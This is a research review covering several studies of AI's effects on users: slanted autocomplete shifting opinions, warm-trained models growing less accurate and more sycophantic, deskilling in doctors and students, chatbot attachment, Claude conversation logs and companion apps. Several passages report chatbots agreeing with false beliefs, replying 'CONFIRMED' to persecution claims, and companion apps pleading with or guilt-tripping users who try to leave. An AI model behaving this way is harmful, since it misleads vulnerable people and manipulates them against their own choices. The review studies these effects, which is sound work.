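Bias can also spread from an algorithm to people without any text. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then showed them a biased algorithm's answer. People changed their answer in 32.7% of cases where the algorithm's answer differed from theirs, compared with 0.3% where it matched, and working with the algorithm increased their bias.

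*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, is a larger successor to the 2023 writing experiment. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons while an assistant offered slanted ways to complete their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, they were unaware of the shift, and explaining the bias before or after the task did not reduce it.

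The size of the shift is less well documented. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a short news summary, puts it at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggestions. That would be a substantial effect to produce without open argument.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) may explain why the warnings failed. People writing with AI tend to stop searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluate and build on the AI's suggestions. A warning may make them more critical of a suggestion, but it doesn't supply the ideas they would have had on their own. The second conversations in the conspiracy experiments did much more to undo false beliefs, perhaps because they rebutted particular claims. A specific counterargument might therefore work better than a general warning that the assistant is biased.

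These experiments used assistants with a consistent slant on a chosen topic and measured attitudes soon after the writing task. They do not show how slanted ordinary assistants are. An assistant that leaned left on some issues and right on others could still change individual opinions, but would not necessarily move a population in either direction.

### Warm models that make more mistakes

Training a model to sound friendly may make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took replies from real conversations and had a model rewrite them to sound warmer, with the aim of keeping their content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

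The article's main result is that the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models'. But the average increase was 7.4 points on plain factual and medical questions, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher. In one example, a user said they were feeling down and thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm one sympathised and agreed.

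On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on such tests could therefore miss the problem. Training three of the models to give cold, direct replies did not cause a similar loss of accuracy, so further training alone does not seem to explain the errors.

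This experiment measured what the models wrote and had no users, so a rough estimate of the effect on people needs a figure from another study. If people followed 80% of wrong answers, as they did in the first puzzle experiment by Shaw and Nave, they would accept about six of the 7.4 extra errors per 100 questions. The true number could be higher if warmth makes people less watchful, or lower if they notice that the model is trying to please them.

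In their first experiment on sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues varied the warmth of a reply's tone separately from whether the reply endorsed the user's behaviour. Tone had no detectable effect on whether users felt they were in the right or on their willingness to repair the relationship. The danger of training for warmth may therefore come mainly from changes in what a model says.

### From one conversation to three weeks

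Most of these results come from a single session, so they do not show whether the effects of flattery build up or fade with repeated use. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. They asked those with a chatbot to discuss personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks. The topics involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

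| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral chatbot |
|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the AI as advisers | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7 |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference |
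| Rating oneself above the average person | No detectable difference |

Both differences were small, about 0.2 standard deviations. For social satisfaction, this means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had used the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The satisfaction result was also exploratory, so it needs replication.

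The results give little support to the idea that effects simply add up over time. The change in whom people preferred to ask for advice appeared early and then persisted. People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, but most of their other reactions to the conversations stayed flat or declined slightly. Rathje and colleagues found an inflated self-image after one conversation. The three-week study did not clearly find this effect, but it compared the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one and used personal rather than political topics.

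The study lasted only three weeks, and the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. A product with memory might have a stronger effect. The study also did not track whether people became more convinced they were right in a particular quarrel, so it cannot show how long the effects found by Cheng and colleagues would last.

### What supportive replies are good for

People often want comfort as well as advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot gave more emotional support than the neutral one and made people feel more valued. Participants rated the two chatbots' practical information about equally. In the three-week study, people also felt better after sessions with the sycophantic chatbot, but it had no detectable advantage for overall emotional well-being.

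Bluntness has drawbacks too. In their discussion study, Naveed and Fain found that people who talked to the accuracy-first version lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the default. Whether that is a benefit or a harm may depend on how well founded the opinion was. The researchers also had 198 other people draft two emails, get feedback from one of the four versions and revise. The accuracy-first version led people to add more words than the mildly sycophantic one did, but the final emails were no better. The task was easy, so honest criticism may have had little to improve.

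It is still unclear whether users would accept a chatbot that was both kind and honest. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version differed from the others in manner as well as in how readily it agreed, so users may have rated it low because of how it disagreed rather than because it disagreed. If so, developers could make a chatbot disagree more considerately and lose little approval. If people dislike being contradicted at all, a chatbot that corrects them will keep getting lower ratings however gently it does so.

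## Lasting effects on skills and attachment

A doctor who works with an AI system for months may get worse at working without it, and someone who chats with an AI every evening may come to miss it. To detect such effects, researchers have to measure people after repeated use or after the AI is taken away. Studies of skills range from tests taken minutes after using a chatbot to a Norwegian hospital study lasting three and a half years. The main trials on attachment lasted four weeks.

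### Fewer growths found after AI arrived

Doctors use colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen, using image-recognition programs rather than chatbots.

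Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics for about three months before and three months after they introduced AI for colonoscopy. Once it was introduced, the clinics used the AI on some days but not others, so the same 19 doctors still did some examinations without it. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it.

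absolute fall = 28.4 − 22.4 = 6.0 percentage points

relative fall = 6.0 ÷ 28.4 = 21%

Both figures describe the same change. In every 1,000 patients, the doctors would find adenomas in 224 instead of 284. The difference of 60 is 6% of all patients, but about one in five of those in whom the doctors would previously have found adenomas. The uncertainty range for the absolute fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, or a relative fall of roughly 6% to 37%.

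The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was about the same in both periods. But doctors found only about six of these per 100 examinations, so the study could easily have missed a large relative change.

### Other possible causes of the fall

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed at the same time. In January 2022, soon after the clinics introduced AI, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience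 would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

The later patients were also slightly younger, and adenomas are more common in older people. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and alarming symptoms. However, they had no data on how long each inspection of the bowel took, which might have shown whether the doctors were rushing.

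Chance may have exaggerated the fall too. A clinic that has an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, whatever equipment it uses. This regression to the mean may be why the clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. The fall was also much larger among the five women, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, though this difference could be due to chance. If the five women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about 2 points.

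The results with the AI switched on are another reason for caution. In those examinations, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% when they worked unaided before the AI arrived, though this difference could be due to chance. If the AI was useful and the doctors had become worse only at working alone, one would expect the rate with AI to be above 28.4%. The busier schedule or the change in patients may have lowered detection in all examinations, or the doctors may have become less attentive whether or not the AI was on.

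If using AI makes doctors worse at working alone, trials that compare aided and unaided examinations may overstate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points, and note that doctors in such trials may do their unaided examinations less well because they are also using AI. In the Polish clinics, a comparison limited to the later period would show AI raising detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, even though both figures are below the original rate.

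### Testing doctors after the AI is gone

A later study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) 5 millimetres or larger.

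| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| All | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

AI helped only the inexperienced doctors. After the AI was removed, neither group's rate differed detectably from its rate before the AI was introduced. But the uncertainty is considerable, and the results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of up to about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

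The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have become used to its help, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian study also did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would not show whether doctors had become worse at finding small ones.

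The Norwegian study is also a before-and-after comparison. The inexperienced doctors' final examinations took place, on average, two years after their first. The doctors would normally have improved in that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI. The same applies to a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that result reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better later, but the study included only six doctors.

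The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI and found only the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order.

### Learning with AI

Students and trainees face a different risk: they may never acquire the skill. Researchers have studied this risk in randomised experiments. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In four 90-minute sessions, the pupils had a normal maths lesson, practised problems and then took an exam without help. One group practised with their books and notes. A second also had a GPT-4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had a version that gave hints instead of answers.

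Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Those with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the control group in the exam. These are relative differences, so a 17% reduction would lower an exam score of 50 to 41.5.

*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most pupils with the ordinary chatbot asked for the answer, and that the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. The pupils may have done worse because they practised too little, or because they copied wrong solutions. The hint-giving version had both the correct solutions and instructions not to reveal them, so the trial does not show which of these protected learning.

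*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested how people perform after losing access to a reliable AI. Some online participants worked on fractions with help from GPT-5, which had been given the correct answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of these problems, compared with 74% in the control group.

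Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. They therefore kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of 163 in the control group, which probably left more weak mathematicians in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone without help at the start and based exclusions on that test. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%).

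This is still evidence that correct answers from an AI can harm later performance, but it is weaker evidence for the title's claim about persistence. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI skipped 10% of the final problems, compared with 7% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Pay also did not depend on getting answers right, so some people may have lost interest when they no longer had the AI, without having lost any ability.

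In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers with relevant experience to complete two tasks using an unfamiliar software library (a collection of ready-made code). Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. In a quiz straight afterwards, this group scored 4.15 points out of 27 lower than the other half, or about 15% of the available marks. They were not detectably faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

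Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The programmers who relied on it to write or repair their code averaged below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more. But there were only about a dozen people in each category, and they had chosen their own approach, which can skew the comparison. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who had access to the AI but reported not using it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Since neither group had help, the non-users were probably more able or more determined to begin with.

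| Study | Time with AI | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors | About 3 months | 21% fewer patients with a growth found |
| Norwegian doctors | 134 examinations each on average | No detectable change |
| Maths pupils, ordinary chatbot | Four sessions | 17% lower exam scores |
| Fractions, second experiment | 10–15 minutes | 71% solved, compared with 77% |
| Programmers | Up to 35 minutes | 4.15 points lower out of 27 |

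The last three studies tested people almost immediately, so none of them shows whether people who had used AI would catch up with a little practice or fall further behind. Longer studies would also have to stop the control group from using AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. If many people in a control group do this, the study will underestimate the effect of using AI.

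### AI use and critical thinking

Surveys can cover years of ordinary use. Shen and Tamkin cite a 2025 survey by Gerlich that linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking and to leaving more mental work to machines. They warn that such surveys may not show what AI use causes.

Using AI may weaken critical thinking because people practise it less, but people who dislike hard thinking may also use AI more. Age, education or type of work may affect both AI use and critical thinking, though adjusting for them removes some of the uncertainty.

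Another problem is that self-ratings can be too low or too high. People who use AI constantly may rate their own thinking lower because they have noticed how much they delegate, even if they would do just as well in a test. In the Turkish trial, pupils with the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as the others, according to Dolan, so a survey of those pupils would not have detected the harm found in the exam.

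### When a lost skill matters

As with calculators, losing a skill may matter very little if the AI is always available and does the task better than its user ever could. It matters more if the AI is sometimes unavailable.

Suppose a doctor working alone finds growths in 28% of patients. With AI the figure rises to 34%, but regular use of AI lowers the doctor's unaided figure to 22%. If the AI is available for a share *a* of patients, then:

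overall detection = 34*a* + 22(1 − *a*)

This equals the original 28% when *a* is one half. A clinic that had AI for 90% of its patients would find growths in 32.8% of them, so patients would benefit on average despite the deskilling. A clinic that had AI for only 30% would find growths in 25.6%, and would have done better not to introduce AI. The Polish figures are less favourable, because detection with AI was also below the original rate. If AI alone caused that drop, even using it for every patient would not make up for the loss.

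A skill can matter even when AI is always available, because someone has to notice the AI's mistakes. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the largest gap was in debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). They suggest that programmers without AI learned this by running into more errors and having to fix them. If so, AI may weaken the ability people need to supervise it. A more reliable AI makes fewer errors, so its users get less practice at catching those that remain.

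For learners, the harm may come later. A pupil who can always ask a chatbot to add fractions may not need to add them by hand, but algebra is harder for someone who never understood fractions. None of these experiments followed learners on to more advanced material.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

People can also come to depend on a chatbot for company. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which MIT and OpenAI researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

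On average, people finished the study slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The study had no comparison group without the chatbot, so these changes could have had other causes, such as holidays or the time of year.

People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics freely, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used either of the two voices were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. These differences were all tiny, with coefficients of 0.11 or less on scales of 1 to 4 or 1 to 5.

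Another weakness of the comparison between voice and text is that the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which partly depended on the version people were given. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4. Someone who used text for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, but someone who used the expressive voice for that long was not. Comparing people who spent the same time means comparing different kinds of people, which random assignment is supposed to prevent.

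### Heavy use or heavy users

Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to almost 28. Although the trial was randomised, the researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot, so this result is a correlation.

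The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which deals with the simplest objection, that lonely people used the chatbot more from the beginning. This adjustment does not account for changes during the study. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more, without the chatbot causing any of the loneliness. The influence may also run both ways, with loneliness leading people to the chatbot and long conversations leaving less time for friends.

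Loneliness at the start of the study strongly predicted loneliness at the end. People who had used companion chatbots before the study were more dependent at the end, as were those who trusted ChatGPT more. These are also correlations, and the researchers measured trust only at the end, so dependence may have increased trust.

Researchers could test the effects of heavy use by randomly assigning people to no chatbot, five minutes a day or half an hour a day. Some people would ignore their assignment, but comparing the groups as assigned would still show the effect of asking people to use a chatbot more. The ChatGPT trial was part of a larger project in which Phang and colleagues developed the methods for estimating time spent and detecting emotional content in messages. The section "Conversation logs and platform data" covers how many users show signs of attachment.

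### Chatbots that seek a relationship

Researchers can more easily assign participants a chatbot that behaves in a certain way than control how long they spend with it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of an open model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and seeking friendship. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences.

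In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional matters, and others discussed politics. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---:|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
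| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 points |
| Helpfulness of the AI | No detectable difference |
| Emotional health | No detectable difference |
| Social health, including loneliness | No detectable difference |

The points are on scales from 0 to 100. A moderately warm version produced the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off. The researchers estimated that typical models released in 2025 were a little less warm than the version that produced the most attachment.

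People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Their sadness at the end of conversations increased, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Developers who rely on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot later, and would not notice their attachment to it.

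Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a possible sign of dependency. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. It does not amount to addiction, in which people continue despite harm to themselves. The researchers found no such harm from the relationship-seeking versions, and they think a likelier risk for most people is that chatbots take time away from more beneficial activities.

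The researchers also tried to measure attachment through behaviour, by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end. Overall, 44% did so, with no detectable difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. The evidence that warm chatbots increase attachment therefore comes mainly from what people said about their feelings and intentions.

Kirk and colleagues gave some people a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations. These people noticed that it remembered them, but its memory had little effect on most outcomes. The topic of conversation had more effect. People who discussed emotional matters relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics. In the ChatGPT trial, people assigned to personal topics were less dependent than the comparison group, but that group could talk about anything, including their private lives,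 so the two results may not conflict.

### Relief from loneliness

Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness, which the four-week trials do not necessarily contradict. Kirk and colleagues found that people's mood improved more after talking to a warm version of the chatbot than to a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month and did not lead to better emotional or social health. Surveys taken just after a chat may therefore show a real benefit that has disappeared by the time a longer study measures it.

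Neither four-week trial can show whether using a chatbot every day is better for lonely people than not using one, because neither randomly assigned anyone to go without. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had only one conversation, but people were not randomly assigned between the two trials. Compared with this group, people who had discussed emotional matters for a month had similar emotional health, and those who had discussed politics had slightly better emotional health. This suggests that, on average, the emotional conversations had no lasting effect on emotional health.

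These averages come from adults in the general population who used a chatbot briefly each day under the researchers' supervision. People who spend hours a day with a companion app, or who turn to one during a mental health crisis, may react very differently. A longer trial could give some lonely people a companion chatbot and others an equal amount of human contact, then follow up with both groups some months after the chatbot is taken away.

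## Conversation logs and platform data

The four-week trials of attachment asked people to use a chatbot for a few minutes a day. Conversation logs record how people use chatbots when nobody has given them a task, including the few who talk to one for hours or let it make their decisions. Researchers can use these logs to see how often a worrying pattern appears among millions of users.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

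Sharma and colleagues analysed 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They gave separate ratings for three kinds of disempowerment potential: distortion of a user's beliefs, value judgements and actions. They also rated four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make disempowerment more likely. Each rating was none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Scale | What a severe rating means | Moderate or severe conversations examined |
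|---|---|---:|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 7,200 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | 7,883 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions | 13,172 |
| Authority projection (amplifying) | The user submits to the AI as a master or deity | 539 |
| Attachment (amplifying) | The user's sense of identity depends on the AI | 4,150 |
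| Reliance and dependency (amplifying) | The user cannot get through the day without the AI | 3,850 |
| Vulnerability (amplifying) | The user is in an acute crisis or in danger | 31,222 |

The analysis had four steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.
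2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the remaining conversations on the seven scales. If it found moderate or severe potential for a distortion, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user regretting a message they had sent.
3. The same model described how the user and the AI had behaved.
4. A program grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from these summaries without reading the conversations.

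### How common the warning signs were

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two distortions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale with a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day:

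100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential

This assumes that the rate for Claude in one December week also applies to the other chatbot, which may have different users and behave differently.

The risk varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations. An overall rate can therefore fall because more programmers start using a chatbot, even if its responses to people with relationship problems don't improve.

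When the AI risked distorting someone's view of reality, it usually did so by agreeing too readily, and rarely by making things up. In some conversations it replied "CONFIRMED" to claims that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user. The potential distortion was most often about what another person thought or felt, which the AI could not know. These conversations tended to escalate, much like the simulated ones in which a sycophantic chatbot made a careful reasoner certain of something false.

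Conversations with potential for the other two distortions were usually more stable. Users repeatedly asked who was right in a quarrel or what to write to a partner, and generally accepted the answer. These users were asking the chatbot to decide for them, whereas in the persuasion experiments researchers had told it to change people's minds.

The model also flagged signs of actual distortion. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most of them still held the belief. In 0.018%, or about 270, users had taken an action that seemed to conflict with their values, such as sending the AI-drafted messages described at the start of the report. The model flagged no cases of distorted value judgements, which would be hard to detect because people may not notice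 that their judgement has changed.

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. That is reasonable if the model made few false positives, but the researchers had only a handful of confirmed cases to check it against.

### How accurate the ratings were

To test the main ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74.29% of the time and came within one level 96.29% of the time. The second figure is limited evidence of accuracy, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". With only one human rater, the test also can't measure how much people would agree with each other.

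Even a small error rate can distort the count of something rare. The 0.076% figure represents about 1,140 conversations. If the model wrongly rated one in 200 of the 110,233 conversations it examined as severe, it would produce about 550 false alarms, nearly half of the 1,140. A test on 50 conversations is too small to rule out such an error rate.

The initial screening introduced errors in the other direction. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, it removed about 12% of the conversations that the full analysis would have marked as moderate or severe on at least one scale. The true number of severe cases could therefore be higher or lower than the published number.

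The judge was also a Claude model, and the conversations it rated were with Claude, 62% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If neither model recognises a certain kind of flattery, the judge will miss it when the other model writes it. A model from another company could rate the same conversations as a check, though it might miss some of the same things.

The researchers looked at each conversation separately. They could not tell whether the 1,140 severe cases came from 1,140 people or from a much smaller group who returned repeatedly. They also could not see whether, for example, a friend talked someone out of a false belief the next day. This method can also miss a danger that builds up over several conversations. OpenAI describes recognising risks that become clear only over time as "a difficult, long-term challenge".

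### What users rated highly

Claude users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. They found the same pattern across topics.

Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief also got above-average ratings, while those showing signs of distorted actions got much lower ones. This is probably because people who regret a message know something went wrong, whereas people who have come to believe in a conspiracy may think the chatbot helped them discover the truth. A company monitoring its ratings would notice the regretted messages but could easily miss the false beliefs.

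The ratings do not show that users preferred the risky replies, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. People who bring a chatbot their personal troubles may also rate replies more generously in general.

The researchers also tested whether training would reward such behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the best ones using one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict what people will prefer. This selection did not change the share of disempowering replies much in either direction. Users apparently liked these replies, but the preference model neither favoured them nor did much to discourage them.

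### Why the share rose during 2025

Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues used them to look for changes between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual distortion became more common in the summer, then less common towards the end of the period.

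People talked more about riskier topics, which explains part of the rise, but the share of risky conversations also increased within those topics. New models may have contributed too, since the rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and a change caused entirely by a new model should appear soon after its release.

Users also showed more signs of vulnerability as the year went on. They may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback.

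Better models could have raised the share of risky conversations without any increase in their number. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 are risky and 400 are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model eliminates 300 of the complaints, users rate only 700 conversations, and the risky share rises from 5% to 7.1%. Sharma and colleagues think several of these causes probably operated together.

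### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentages of ChatGPT users who showed signs of emotional attachment or a mental health emergency in October 2025. Platformer, a technology newsletter, multiplied these percentages by the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
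|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |

By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October rates still held, about 1.35 million of them would show signs of attachment and 630,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI had warned in October that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed, and that later figures might not be comparable.

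These percentages are not directly comparable with those for Claude, because OpenAI counted users and messages while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. For example, if each conversation independently had a 0.076% chance of severe reality distortion potential, someone who had 20 conversations in a week would have about a 1.5% chance of at least one. Such conversations probably cluster among a few people, which would make the share of users affected much lower.

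OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms are a particular problem with rare conditions. Suppose that 500 in every million users are in an emergency, and that a detector finds 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. For every million users, it would flag 450 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The company would then report a rate of 0.145%, almost three times the true rate of 0.05%. OpenAI's post does not give the error rates needed to correct its estimates.

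Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had caused anyone's illness, because some people in any large population have psychosis or mania, and some of them will use a chatbot. To look for an effect, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who do not use one, or follow people from before they started using one. The section "Incident reports, court cases and surveys" covers clinical and legal cases of delusion.

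OpenAI also reported in a post that an update to its GPT-5 model had led to about 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's guidelines in conversations showing emotional reliance. This figure measures the model's behaviour by OpenAI's own standard. The post does not show whether users then became less attached.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Researchers without access to an app's logs can learn something about it by using it themselves. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now".

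Two of the researchers classified the replies. They counted a reply as manipulative if it contained, for example, a complaint that the user was leaving too soon, a plea to stay, a hint about something the user would miss or a description of physically holding the user back.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---:|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
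| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Adding Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31.2%. Companion apps do not have to respond this way, since Flourish did not.

De Freitas and colleagues point out that most of these apps earn more when people stay longer, which gives the companies a motive to discourage users from leaving. The audit does not establish that anyone designed the replies to do this. Several of the apps offer a range of characters, some created by users, and a model playing a devoted girlfriend may produce clingy replies without any instruction to keep people online. The effect on a user who wants to leave could be the same either way.

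De Freitas and colleagues examined real conversations from two chatbots and an earlier experiment, and found that between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell. If users of the five apps say goodbye as often as this, about 4% to 9% of their conversations would include a manipulative reply of this kind. People said goodbye more often in longer conversations, so the most engaged users would probably see more of these replies.

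The researchers tested the effect of these replies on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then chose a farewell message to send. The chatbot gave one of six replies, assigned at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Polite farewell (control group) | 16 | 0.2 |
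| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
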